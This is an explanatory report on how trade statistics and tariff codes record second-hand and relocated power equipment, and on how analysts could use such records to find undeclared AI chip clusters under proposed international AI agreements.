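# Second-hand and Relocated Power Equipment in Trade Monitoring

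## Why monitors watch power equipment, and what the second-hand market supplies

Trade monitoring of power equipment is one way to look for undeclared clusters, which are large groups of AI chips that their owners have not reported as a law or agreement requires. A large cluster needs as much electricity as a town. The turbines, generators and transformers that supply it are heavy and costly, and many cross a border on the way to the buyer, where customs records them. An analyst who compares those records with a country's known power plants and declared data centers may find equipment with no evident user. This method works well for new equipment shipped straight from a manufacturer, but much less well for second-hand equipment, and AI data center developers now buy a good deal of second-hand equipment.

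### Hidden clusters and their electricity

These agreements are still proposals, and most would limit AI development by controlling the chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and confine every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to a monitored facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia data center chip; an H100-equivalent is the same computing power in any make of chip.) But inspectors can't check clusters they don't know about, and Scher and colleagues warn that mutual suspicion of secret clusters could make the agreement collapse. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise treat verifying the absence of hidden data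 centers as a separate task from checking the declared ones.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten verification methods, two of which bear on power equipment. Energy monitoring uses data from the electricity grid to estimate how much computing a site could be doing. Customs data analysis looks for unexplained patterns in imports and exports, such as a surge of AI chips into a region far beyond what its declared facilities need. The paper treats the two methods separately, but monitoring the trade in turbines and transformers combines them. It also covers a gap in grid data, because a cluster that generates its own electricity may not appear on any utility's meters but must still obtain generators.

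Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The chip itself uses 700 watts of that, and most of the rest goes to the processors, memory, fans and network gear around it. They equate 130 MW to the power use of roughly 120,000 American homes. A load of that size usually needs a substation and large transmission lines, which they note are visible even in publicly available satellite images.

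According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellite search is reliable for sites above about 10 MW, or some 10,000 H100s, but may fail below that because the cooling equipment is less distinctive. A 10 MW cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building that small. At 1 MW, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket. At 100 kW, the whole cluster fits in a shipping container.

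The 10 MW figure rests on little evidence, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from a single open study, in which an image classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed four, all between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. It is also based on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that deliberate concealment could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10 to 130 MW. Epoch AI, a research group that maps data centers from satellite images, permits and company documents, also acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that many sites under 100 MW may escape its search and could together hold significant computing power. A second, independent sign would be most useful in this range, and a site of 50 or 100 MW still needs machinery that somebody has to buy and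 ship.

Scher and Thiergart make a serious case against relying on power at all. Developers are learning to train one model across many separate sites. Twenty clusters of 5,000 H100s could replace one of 100,000, and each would draw only about 6 MW, while some 500 data centers already exceed 10 MW. Chips' computing per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, on their figures. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028. Power per H100-equivalent would fall from 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. At the later ratio, the computing power of 100,000 H100s would need about 44 MW instead of 130.

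Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitors should track chips from the factory first and watch data centers second. That order seems right, but tracking from the factory misses chips that left before tracking began, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Those chips still need electricity, so monitoring power equipment is best treated as a backstop for large clusters. It is no help near the draft treaty's 16-chip limit, where the load would be about 20 kilowatts.

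### What the machines do

A gas turbine compresses air and burns fuel in it, and the hot gas spins blades on a shaft. The shaft turns a generator, which converts the motion into electricity. A piston engine can also drive the generator, and some data center developers now choose piston engines because turbines are so hard to get. A generator and the turbine or engine that drives it are together called a generating set.

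Aeroderivative turbines, which are based on an aircraft engine design, matter here because they are compact and quick to install. Some contain an engine that has flown. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jet engine shortages threaten AI data center expansion*, the American firm ProEnergy converts used engines of a type that powered the Boeing 767 into trailer-mounted units of 48 MW each. By October 2025, it had delivered more than 1 gigawatt (1,000 MW) of them to two data center clients. GE Vernova and other manufacturers also build aeroderivatives new. Tom's Hardware's *Data centers turn to commercial aircraft jet engines bolted onto trailers* describes aeroderivatives in general as retired aircraft engines, which is too broad. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the turbine type alone whether a unit in a record is second-hand.

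Purchases for a single cluster are unlikely to cause a surge in trade figures, because a cluster needs so few generating units. Three 48 MW units would power the 130 MW cluster, and a fourth would provide a spare. A 10 MW cluster, the smallest that satellite search can reliably find, could run on one small turbine.

Transformers change the voltage of an electricity supply and have almost no moving parts. A generator of this size typically produces electricity at ten to twenty thousand volts. A generator step-up transformer raises that to the hundred thousand volts or more of a transmission line, and other transformers lower it in stages at the far end. A cluster on the grid needs step-down transformers, and a cluster beside its own turbines still needs transformers to match the generators' voltage to the servers'. Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a figure slightly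 above the megawatts delivered. For example, a 130 MW load with a typical power factor of 0.9 needs about 145 MVA.

Ordinary data centers buy all of this too. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and substations as the three features that distinguish an AI data center in satellite images, and even a modest site can have all three. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* maps a site with about 20,000 H100-equivalents on 16 MW and marks a substation, on-site power and backup power. An import of generating sets is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it becomes interesting when no declared site, factory or utility accounts for it.

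### From customs declaration to trade statistics

When a turbine enters a country, the importer or a broker files a declaration that gives its value, its origin, usually its weight, and its code in the Harmonized System (HS), the international list of six-digit codes for traded goods. The statistical office then combines all declarations with the same code, period and partner country into one line of a table, which does not show individual machines.

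The United States is a well-documented example. The Census Bureau's *International Trade* explains that the figures come from forms and reports that traders file with customs for virtually all shipments. The Census Bureau's *Foreign Trade History* adds that the import records are those filed within ten days of a good's entry. According to the Census Bureau's *USATrade Online Technical Documentation*, the data are a complete count of that paperwork. They have no sampling error, though late filings, wrong entries and undocumented shipments still distort them. The port-level tables list the six-digit code, the port, the means of transport and the customs value, which is normally the price paid without freight, insurance or duty.

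Several definitions in that document affect how used machines are recorded. For imports, "country" means the country of manufacture, so a turbine that a German factory built and a Brazilian utility ran for twenty years would appear in the American tables under Germany, with no record of Brazil. For exports, the tables separate domestic goods from foreign goods that leave in substantially the condition in which they arrived. A foreign-built turbine that an American workshop has substantially rebuilt could therefore move from the foreign group to the domestic one. Shipping weight could help an analyst tell a large machine from a crate of parts, but it is recorded only for air and sea freight, so a trailer that crosses the Mexican border by road has none. No field in the release records whether a good is new or used.

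The Census Bureau also withholds some figures. The law forbids it to publish anything that would identify a business, so it may combine the figures for several ports or leave out a value or a weight. This probably affects turbines more than most goods because they have few sellers and few buyers.

Other countries work in broadly the same way. UN Comtrade's *Concepts and definitions of International Merchandise Trade Statistics* notes that national authorities compile the data and largely follow United Nations recommendations. According to a methodological note on OECD trade data at AllThatStats, the basic rule is to record goods that add to or subtract from a country's stock of material resources, with customs records as the main source. This rule excludes machines that change owners without leaving the country, as well as some goods that cross a border.

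### Second-hand equipment and its sources

Sellers use the terms for used machinery loosely. Here, second-hand equipment means any machine that was in service before its current transfer, regardless of any work done on it since. A refurbished machine is a second-hand machine that a workshop has inspected, repaired and tested so that it can be used again. Remanufacturing goes further, using an industrial process to rebuild the machine to its original working condition, often with new parts. A relocated plant is a power plant, or a main part of one, that has been taken down at one site and set up at another. These categories overlap, since a relocated plant's turbines may well be refurbished on the way.

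Retired and mothballed power plants are the most obvious source (a mothballed plant is one whose owner has shut it down but keeps it fit to restart). Rental companies, another source, move trailer-mounted generating sets from customer to customer, so their equipment is second-hand after its first hire, even if they never sell it. Refurbishers buy worn machines, overhaul and resell them, and also trade in parts. POWER's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix* reported in early 2026 that, according to experts at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body, late deliveries of new blades had led to more reuse, remanufacturing and repair of turbine components. Some large turbines left the factory without their rotors or blades, for crews to install on site later, so one machine may arrive in several shipments, months apart.

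Airlines supply retired engines, which count as aircraft equipment until a firm like ProEnergy converts them. Cryptocurrency mines, the last source, are unusual because they often offer a whole electrical installation rather than a single machine. A mine is a hall of computers that run around the clock to earn digital coins, and it has its own substation and transformers. The US Energy Information Administration, whose count Koopmanschap and Barten cite, identified 137 mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. When a mine closes, a buyer can remove the transformers or take over the site.

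### The shortage of new turbines

This matters mainly because new turbines are hard to buy. On 9 November 2026 Reuters reported that utilities and data center developers were searching the world for second-hand machines because a new gas turbine now takes six years on average to deliver in the United States, according to Aurora Tenorio of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The firm estimates worldwide orders at more than 100 gigawatts and production capacity at 60 to 70. Factories are expanding, but analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expect capacity of only 87 gigawatts in 2028, against demand of 129.

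Other counts show a boom of similar size. The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* summarizes two of them. A workshop report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and its partners puts 2025 orders at about 103 gigawatts. A separate tally by Bobby Noble of EPRI lists 846 turbines totaling 100.3 gigawatts in 2025, up from 399 turbines totaling 58.2 gigawatts in 2024. The number of turbines in Noble's tally more than doubled while their capacity rose by 72 percent, so the average turbine on order shrank from about 146 MW to 119 MW. That fits what the EPRI experts told POWER, that data centers compete with utilities mainly for turbines of 30 to 100 MW.

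The six-year average probably overstates the wait for small machines. Noble wrote in March 2026 that they took 18 to 36 months, which is still a long wait for a developer that has already ordered chips. Dan Poole, whose company ReflowX brokers used turbines, told Reuters in November that a new 14.5 MW turbine would take five years. His business gives him a reason to quote a long wait for new turbines, though the market may also have tightened between March and November.

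Used machines are cheaper and quicker to get, which has attracted large buyers. In April 2026, Crusoe, a builder of AI data centers, ordered 13 aeroderivative turbines from ProEnergy totaling 650 MW, enough to run half a million H100s at 1.3 kilowatts per chip. A supplier told Reuters that developers sometimes install more than 100 small turbines at one site and mix models and brands.

Reuters found no reliable estimate of how much the second-hand market contributes to the global turbine supply, which is worth about $25 billion a year. One analyst it interviewed doubted that used machines could make up for much of the delay. Without knowing the normal level of second-hand trade, a monitor has no baseline for judging whether a purchase is abnormal. An evader, meaning a party that builds or runs an undeclared cluster, would be shopping among many lawful buyers who want the same machines for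 the same purpose, so it is unclear whether trade data would reveal a second-hand purchase.

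## Deciding whether a transfer enters trade statistics at all

When a second-hand turbine does not appear in a country's trade figures, an analyst first needs to know whether it should. Statisticians deliberately leave out many lawful transfers, so a missing record is often no sign of concealment. They work from the recommendations in *International Merchandise Trade Statistics: Concepts and Definitions 2010* (IMTS 2010), though countries depart from them in places. The UN Statistical Commission adopted a successor, IMTS 2026, in March 2026, according to its *Report on the fifty-seventh session* (2026). National figures still largely follow the 2010 text, according to UN Comtrade, the United Nations trade database.

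### Crossing a border

The basic test is whether a good, new or used, changes a country's stock by crossing its border. Paragraph 1.37 includes used industrial equipment, so a thirty-year-old turbine that a Spanish utility sells to a Moroccan one belongs in both countries' trade figures. A company that permanently transfers a turbine to its own foreign subsidiary has also exported it, even if no sale takes place.

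A transfer within one country does not enter trade statistics, however far the machine travels. For example, if the workshop and the sites are all in the United States, Crusoe's order of 13 turbines converted from old aircraft engines by ProEnergy would leave no trade record, except perhaps for imports of the engines. This seriously limits trade monitoring in a large country, where a buyer may find everything it needs at home.

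Paragraph 1.48 excludes a sale in place, in which the equipment changes owners without moving. If a foreign company buys a closed mining site and leaves the transformers on their foundations, the country has the same transformers as before, so the sale does not enter trade statistics. If the new owner later ships them abroad, they become an export on the day they leave.

Buying a foreign company also does not by itself enter its equipment in trade statistics. The buyer of a foreign rental firm acquires shares, and the firm's turbines stay where they are, so a fleet of several hundred megawatts can come under new control without any customs document. Later shipments between the parent and its new subsidiary do count, unless they are temporary.

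The balance of payments, another set of official figures, tracks changes of ownership instead of border crossings. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) sets the standard for it. In the IMF's *Goods and Services Account*, a draft chapter of the new manual, the goods account covers international transactions in goods that can change owners, so it may include some purchases that trade statistics omit. The IMF also considers it good practice for countries to publish a table reconciling the two sets of figures. The table gives totals, so an analyst could rarely identify a single power plant in it, but a large adjustment for goods that changed owners without crossing the border would be a reason to ask the statistical office what they were.

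### Rentals

Whether statisticians count a rented machine depends on the kind of lease. UN Comtrade reproduces the rule in paragraph 1.28. Under a financial lease, the user takes on the rights, risks, rewards and responsibilities that go with the machine and is in economic terms its owner, so statisticians should count the machine when it crosses the border. Any other lease is an operating lease, and under paragraph 1.51 they should leave the machine out because the owner has only lent it and expects it back.

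To apply this rule properly, an official would have to read the contract to find out who pays for an overhaul, who bears the loss if the turbine fails or its resale price collapses, and whether the user can buy it cheaply at the end of the lease. Offices seldom have that information, and paragraph 1.28 says that financial and operating leases are hard to tell apart in practice, so it allows offices to use the lease's length as an indication. A lease of a year or more suggests a financial lease, and a shorter one suggests an operating lease.

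For an eleven-month rental, the definition and the one-year test normally give the same answer, but for a three-year rental they can conflict. Suppose a turbine has a working life of 25 years, and the rental company maintains it throughout the rental and takes it back afterwards. The user has the turbine for about an eighth of its life and carries little of the risk, so this is an operating lease under the definition but a financial lease under the one-year test. The definition should prevail, since duration is only an indication in the text. However, an office that has only the start and end dates will probably count the machine, while its counterpart in the other country may not.

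Rental payments can help identify equipment leased from abroad. The IMF draft treats the operating lease of a tangible asset as a service, so payments to a foreign rental company belong in the statistics on trade in services. The office or central bank that surveys those payments should know who makes them.

Company accounts may also help identify leased equipment. Since 2019, international accounting standards have required companies using leased assets to show most leases longer than twelve months on their own balance sheets, including those that statisticians call operating leases. Statistical manuals still treat operating leases separately, and in 2026 the IMF proposed keeping this distinction in its next manual on monetary and financial statistics. A turbine that trade statistics exclude may therefore appear as an asset in the user's published accounts, though usually within a total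 that also covers leased offices and vehicles.

### Temporary entry, and the machine that stays

Temporary admission covers goods that enter a country and are expected to leave in the same state, apart from ordinary wear. Paragraphs 1.43 and 1.44 exclude these goods from trade statistics because they don't add to the country's stock in any lasting way. Temporary admission is usually a customs procedure and an operating lease is a contract, so the same equipment, such as a trailer-mounted turbine hired for a summer, could fall under both.

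*Imports and exports of goods (P.61 and P.71)*, an extract from national accounts rules that the European Union has since replaced, excludes goods that leave a country temporarily, generally return within a year in their original state, and do not change owners. These include goods under an operating lease. The extract gives construction equipment as an example of movable equipment that goes abroad without a change of owner.

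Customs offices normally have a better record of temporary admissions than the trade statistics do. The importer declares the goods under a separate procedure, gets a date by which they must leave, and often deposits money or a guarantee against the unpaid duty. However, a rental company doesn't have to use this procedure, and may find an ordinary import declaration simpler where the duty on turbines is low or zero. The statistical office might then count a machine that the rules exclude.

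The exclusion depends on what people expect when the machine arrives, and those expectations may change. Under paragraph 1.39, if an owner sends equipment abroad for temporary use and then sells it there, the sending country should record an export and the receiving country an import at the time of the sale. Suppose a rental company sends a 48 MW turbine abroad for ten months and the customer decides to keep it. Statisticians correctly excluded the turbine when it arrived, and they can easily miss the sale because nothing crosses the border that day. The buyer may be the only party with a reason to contact customs, either to pay the duty or to have the guarantee released. Statisticians in the sending country are even less likely to learn of the sale.

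The sale of a rental turbine already in the host country looks much like a sale in place under paragraph 1.48, since the machine does not move in either case. But unlike a power plant that has stood in the country for decades, the turbine requires a correction to the host country's recorded stock. It crossed the border without entering the trade statistics, and the sale is the first occasion to add it.

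A monitor's best check is a list of temporary admissions whose deadline has passed with no matching departure. Extensions or late paperwork will explain some of them. The rest would include machines that a local buyer has acquired, so any large generating set among them is worth asking the importer about.

### Repair, processing and transit

Paragraph 1.57 excludes goods that go abroad for repair and come back. A generator with new windings is still the same generator, and its owner has bought a service. Goods sent for processing, which produces something different, are included both when they leave and when they return. The distinction matters for second-hand equipment because workshops do a wide range of work. Cleaning and re-blading a turbine looks like repair, while converting an aircraft engine into a power turbine looks like processing. Remanufacturing is somewhere between the two,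 and two offices could reasonably disagree about how to classify it.

Customs procedures can treat repair as processing. UN Comtrade divides total imports into foreign goods, goods returning unchanged, goods arriving for processing, and goods returning after processing abroad. It derives the last two categories from an international customs convention whose processing procedures also cover repair. An office that builds its totals from procedure codes without removing repairs may therefore count an overhauled turbine as an import. Many countries do not report these subdivisions, so an analyst who sees only total imports can't tell an overhauled turbine returning home from a newly bought one.

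Turbine workshops also exchange units, taking in a customer's worn engine and sending back another of the same model. The paperwork resembles that of a repair, and only the serial numbers would show the difference. Strictly, though, two machines have changed owners and neither has returned to where it came from, so the exclusion for repairs should not apply.

Transit is simpler. Under paragraphs 1.41 and 1.42, a country leaves out goods that merely pass through it. South Africa and Zambia would count a transformer that travels between them through Botswana, but Botswana would not. The recorded destination can be wrong, however. According to UN Comtrade, exporting countries should record the last country to which the goods are known to be going at the time of export. If the buyer diverts the transformer on the way, the export figure remains under the original country. The transit country's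 customs office should still have the transit declaration, which gives the place where the goods were due to leave.

### Free zones and customs warehouses

A free zone is an area that goods can enter free of import duty, and a customs warehouse is a place where they can be stored on the same terms. A machine in either place is physically in the country, but whether it is included in the statistics depends on the country's trade system, meaning the parts of its territory that the statistics cover. UN Comtrade describes a general system, which covers the whole territory, and a special system, which has a relaxed and a strict version. Free circulation is the area where the owner can use or sell goods without customs restrictions, and inward processing is work on foreign goods that will leave the country again.

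| Where the machine arrives | General system | Relaxed special system | Strict special system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free circulation | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Premises for inward processing | Counted | Counted | Left out |
| Industrial free zone | Counted | Counted | Left out |
| Customs warehouse | Counted | Left out | Left out |
| Commercial free zone | Counted | Left out | Left out |

Under the special system, a generating set could run for years in a commercial free zone without being recorded as an import. This is worth checking in any zone that admits data centers. The exporting country should still record the machine's departure, because it applies its own rules rather than the host's. The zone authority and the warehouse keeper should also have inventories, which customs can inspect.

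Under the general system, a turbine that spends three months in a dealer's warehouse in a trading hub counts as an import and then as a re-export, meaning an export of foreign goods that have not been substantially changed. Under the special system, it may count as neither. An analyst who adds up only imports could therefore conclude that a hub still has power equipment that has already left, or overlook the hub entirely.

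### American and European practice

The United States publishes import figures on two bases. General imports include goods that enter bonded warehouses and foreign-trade zones, the American name for free zones. Imports for consumption count goods when they enter the American market, either directly or from a warehouse or zone. A monitor tracking what is physically in the country should use general imports.

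Under the Foreign Trade Regulations, exporters of most goods that will return within twelve months do not have to submit the electronic filing used to compile the statistics. They must still file if the goods need an export license. The exemption resembles the one-year test for leases, but it depends on when the goods return, not on who bears the risk.

The European Union sets a longer limit. Implementing Regulation 2020/1197 excludes goods for temporary use, including hire and operating leases, from trade statistics if they are expected to stay no more than 24 months, nobody plans to process them, and their owner stays the same. An eighteen-month rental from Texas to the Netherlands would therefore probably appear in American exports but not in Dutch imports. An analyst comparing the two would find 48 MW of exports with no matching imports, even though each country had followed its own rules.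 It makes sense to rule out a rental of between one and two years before treating such a mismatch as suspicious.

The European Union uses the special system for trade with the rest of the world, so its import figures generally exclude goods in customs warehouses and free zones. Trade between member states involves no customs declarations, so statistical offices collect reports directly from companies whose trade exceeds a certain value. A single large turbine may put a small buyer over that threshold, but the buyer has to know that it must report.

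### Eight transfers

The table applies the rules to eight transfers of a used generating set. The last column lists offices and firms that should have their own record of the transfer, whether or not the statistics include it.

| Transfer | Rule | In trade statistics? | Who else should have a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright sale abroad | Used equipment that crosses a border (1.37) | Yes, in both countries | Customs in both countries |
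| Eleven-month rental abroad | Operating lease (1.28, 1.51); often temporary admission too (1.43, 1.44) | No | Host country's customs; the office that surveys trade in services |
| Three-year rental abroad | Out if the owner keeps the risks (1.28, 1.51); in on the one-year test | Depends on the country | Customs; the user's auditor |
| Domestic move | No border crossing | No | Road authority that permits heavy loads; air-quality regulator |
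| Sale in place to a foreign buyer | Change of owner without movement (1.48) | No | Electricity regulator; land registry; central bank |
| Repair abroad and return | Goods for repair (1.57) | No, but some offices may include it | Customs in both countries; the workshop |
| Rental unit bought by its host country | Equipment sent for temporary use and sold there (1.39) | Yes, but easily missed | Host country's customs, in the temporary admission file |
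| Purchase of a foreign company that owns a fleet | Shares change hands, and the machines stay put | No | Company register; foreign-investment and competition authorities |

Suppose that each of the eight transfers involved one 48 MW turbine, for a total of 384 MW. Complete import figures that followed the definitions would include only the turbine sold outright and the rental unit that its host country bought, for a total of 96 MW. An office that missed the purchase of the rental unit would report 48 MW. An office that recorded that purchase but also applied the one-year test to the three-year rental would report 144 MW. Nobody knows the real mix of transfers, so these totals only illustrate the problem.

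The domestic move and the sale in place are the hardest of the eight for an outside monitor, because all the records are held in one country, often by a local office. An agreement that relied on trade data would need separate access to those records. For the company purchase, the buyer's filings may be public, but a shareholder register does not list turbines, so the monitor would need the rental company's own list of machines and their locations.

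### Floating power plants

Some power plants arrive by sea in one piece. The Turkish company Karpowership moors ships carrying generating sets in a customer's harbor and connects them to the grid. The largest of these ships supply about 470 MW each, more than three times the load of a 130 MW cluster. Overlooking one would therefore matter more than overlooking several trailers.

Whether a power ship counts as an import depends on the contract. If the host country's utility buys the ship, it is an import, even though it may arrive under its own power and never pass through a cargo terminal. Customs may have no ordinary declaration for it, which is why European rules record ships when ownership passes between a resident and a foreigner, and allow statistical offices to use ship registers. If the utility charters the ship and the owner keeps the risks, the arrangement is an operating lease and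 the ship is left out of trade statistics. If the owner keeps the ship and sells its electricity, as Karpowership commonly does, the ship is not an import. The electricity is not an import either if the ship generates it inside the host country's own waters.

A barge without an engine is easier to treat as cargo, since it arrives under tow or on the deck of another vessel. In every case, the port authority will know what is at the quay, and the grid operator will know what is connected to the grid. A ship that supplied a cluster directly would not appear in the grid operator's records, but it would still need a berth and fuel deliveries, and it would be large enough to see from a satellite.

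### Rule gaps and collection gaps

The rules for trade statistics exclude operating leases, genuine temporary admissions, repairs, transit and sales in place, so even a perfectly run statistical office would omit them. A monitor must use other records to find them.

Other machines are missing although they belong in the figures. The clearest cases are rental units that the host country buys and machines that someone smuggles in or fails to declare. Free zones are a mixed case, because IMTS 2010 counts the whole economic territory but accepts that some countries can compile figures only for part of it. A monitor can press for better collection of the missing data or ask a statistical office to supplement its customs data. The UN Statistics Division's *International Merchandise Trade Statistics* (2012), a draft manual for the officials who compile the figures, has a chapter on company surveys,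 with examples of how offices have used them to find missing trade. The manual also covers customs procedure codes, which IMTS 2010 recommends as a data field. With those codes, customs could distinguish ordinary purchases from temporary admissions and returns after repair without opening each declaration.

IMTS 2026 mostly addresses data collection. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Towards the new IMTS* (2025), a presentation by the new text's chief editors during drafting, lists the planned changes. Informal cross-border trade and legal goods moved illegally would come into scope, so a smuggled turbine would belong in the figures, although a statistical office would still have to detect it. The new text would state more firmly that customs data alone do not give full coverage, and countries would use the strict special system only as a last resort. The list includes clarifications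 on returned goods but no change to the treatment of leases or temporary admission.

Two planned changes would especially help to trace second-hand machines. One strengthens the advice to record the country that sent an import as well as its country of origin. American import records for a German-built turbine from Brazil would then show both Germany and Brazil, if the authorities published that field. The other encourages countries to record the origin of re-exports, which would make it easier to follow a machine through a trading hub.

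The UN Statistical Commission also welcomed a strategy for implementing the new rules and stressed that countries would need help with it, so they will probably switch at different times. A country that moves from the strict special system to the general one will start counting machines that enter its free zones. An analyst should check for such a switch before attributing a jump in the country's turbine imports to new demand.

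## Finding the tariff code of a second-hand machine

Once an analyst has decided that a transfer belongs in trade statistics, the next task is to find it in the tables, which list goods by tariff code. A used turbine almost always has the same code as a new one. A single power plant can also arrive under several codes, depending on how the shipper packs it and how many ships carry it. The best evidence on how officials choose among these codes comes from American customs rulings, which are letters to importers on how to classify particular goods.

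### Codes and condition

The Harmonized System (HS) sorts all physical goods into four-digit headings and six-digit subheadings. Barrie and Grooby explain in *Going Circular* (2023) that only a few goods can have their own code, so the rest fall into "other" categories. Machinery codes mostly depend on a machine's type, function and power. The World Customs Organization, which maintains the HS, says in its symposium program *Visualising a Greener HS* (2023) that the system does not distinguish used, recycled or refurbished goods.

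Tariff codes do not distinguish second-hand machinery from new machinery, but some other used goods have their own codes. Heading 4012 covers retreaded and used tires, and heading 6309 covers worn clothing. Metal scrap and electronic waste also have codes, though these are for goods at the end of their lives.

Worn clothing shows how hard it is to write a code for used goods. U.S. Customs and Border Protection requires that the clothes show signs of appreciable wear and arrive in bulk or in bales, sacks or similar packing. Importers and officials still ended up in court over the meaning of "appreciable wear". The US trade court settled on noticeable damage or impairment caused by use, according to *Court Finds CBP Rulings Guidance on Imports of Secondhand Clothing Erroneous*, from the trade law firm STR. The clothes in that case faced either no duty or a duty of 28.6 percent, depending on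 their classification. A code for used turbines would be even harder to apply, because a remanufactured turbine may have new blades and perform like a new machine.

Countries can add their own digits after the first six, and some use them to separate new from used. The American schedule has lines for used or rebuilt machine tools, and the European Union's separates used cars from new ones. For power equipment, however, the extra digits depend on type and rating. The EU divides large gas turbines by power, and China divides large transformers by capacity. China controls used machinery through import licenses rather than separate tariff codes. The American codes for turbines, generating sets and transformers also do not separate new from used. Governments revise these digits often, so current schedules may differ from these examples and should be checked.

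The next edition of the HS takes effect on 1 January 2028. The World Customs Organization's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028* reports 299 sets of amendments, with 428 new subheadings and 172 deleted ones. The main changes concern vaccines, dietary supplements, emergency medical supplies and plastic waste. The new edition also covers recycling equipment better, but there is no sign of a code for second-hand machinery.

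Even so, the new edition could cause a break in a trade series that runs through 2028. The World Customs Organization's *Correlation Tables HS 2022* link old codes to new ones and put "ex" before an old code when only some of its goods have moved. Electric toothbrushes, for example, move from subheading 8509.80 to a new code, 8509.50. Recorded trade under the old code will drop in January 2028 even if people buy as many toothbrushes as before. An analyst should check each power-equipment code in these tables before interpreting a rise or fall in trade.

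The US International Trade Commission (USITC), which maintains the American tariff, began adapting it to the new edition in August 2025, according to its *Recommended Modifications in the Harmonized Tariff Schedule* (2026). USITC (2025) has also asked for proposals for the following review, and STR's *ITC Seeks Input on Future Changes to Harmonized System* gives 1 October 2027 as the suggested deadline. A monitor could propose a code for used generating sets, but the code would not take effect until some years after 2028.

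Adding national digits to the tariff code would be quicker than changing the international code. STR's *HTSUS Changes for 2028 Under Review* mentions one American code for medicines that already has more than 70 statistical subdivisions. Separating used large gas turbines from new ones would be a small addition by comparison, though customs would still have to define "used".

### A power plant that arrives in pieces

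Suppose a dealer dismantles a 48 MW gas plant in Germany and ships it to the United States. The main pieces are a gas turbine, a generator and a step-up transformer of about 53 MVA.

A turbine shipped alone belongs in subheading 8411.82, whatever its age, if it is a gas turbine above 5,000 kilowatts (5 MW) and not a turbojet or turbopropeller. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2000) classified new Siemens Westinghouse turbines under the American code 8411.82.80. *Eligibility of an industrial gas turbine which was exported to Norway* (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, 1998) gave the same code to a used General Electric turbine returning from an overhaul.

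The code changes if the turbine and generator arrive together. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Electric Generating Set; Gas Turbine and Electric Generator Imported Together* (1991) dealt with a German turbine and generator in one shipment. Customs classified them in heading 8502, for generating sets, because they shared lubrication and control systems, the generator served as the turbine's starting motor, and companies commonly bought and sold the two machines as a unit. It rejected a suggestion that bolting two shafts together was too loose a connection to make them a generating set. The subheading was 8502.30 at the time and would be 8502.39 today.

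The turbine's two large combustion chambers were to arrive separately. They would probably appear as turbine parts under 8411.99, because the HS Explanatory Notes, the official commentary on the codes, list combustion chambers as an example of such parts.

A missed sailing can undo all this. In U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Protest 1303-95-100455; Steam Turbine; Generator; Generating Set* (1996), an importer had meant to ship a turbine and generator together, but some of the turbine's crates did not fit on the ship. The generator landed on 28 March 1995 and the turbine on 5 April. Customs refused to treat them as a generating set, since American courts have held since 1911 that officials must classify a good in the condition in which it arrives. What the importer had intended did not matter. The turbine went under 8411.82 and the generator under heading 8501, for generators on their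 own. (Customs calls the machine a steam turbine but gives it a gas turbine's code, so one of the two is a slip. The reasoning would be the same for either.)

In this case, monthly tables would show the generator in March and the turbine in April, under different headings and with nothing to connect them. A search for generating sets would find neither. An analyst who found both and counted each as a source of power would record 96 MW of capacity for a 48 MW plant.

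Parts of a generating set that arrive separately can be classified as one machine if they leave a bonded warehouse together. In U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Classification of an Electric Generating Set; Protest No. 1703-07-100066* (2009), a generator from Sweden and a steam turbine from Japan reached Georgia ten days apart in July 2006. They were too big for a warehouse, so the importer entered them into one on paper only and then withdrew them together. The port classified them separately, but headquarters overruled it and classified them as one generating set, based on their condition when they left the warehouse. The agency had earlier reached the same result for turbines and generators that entered a foreign-trade zone separately and left it together.

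The two American import series could therefore record the same machine differently. General imports would probably show a Swedish generator and a Japanese turbine, while imports for consumption would show a generating set. Before treating these records as two purchases, an analyst should ask customs whether a warehouse entry connects them.

Under General Rule 2(a) of the HS, an incomplete machine takes the code of the complete one if it has the same essential character, and an unassembled machine is classified as if assembled. Customs has applied this rule generously. The Siemens Westinghouse turbines lacked only minor components, but in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of an incomplete Generating Set from Japan* (2007), a steam generating set with an 820 MVA generator was to arrive without its two rotors, the heavy spinning shafts at the center of the turbine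 and the generator. Customs still classified it as a generating set, without explaining how it had the essential character of one without its rotors. The rotors were to follow in a separate entry, most likely under codes for parts.

A record of a generating set does not prove that a relocated plant can run, and a large shipment of parts a few months later may belong to a machine already in the figures. The import file would settle both points because it lists the contents of each crate.

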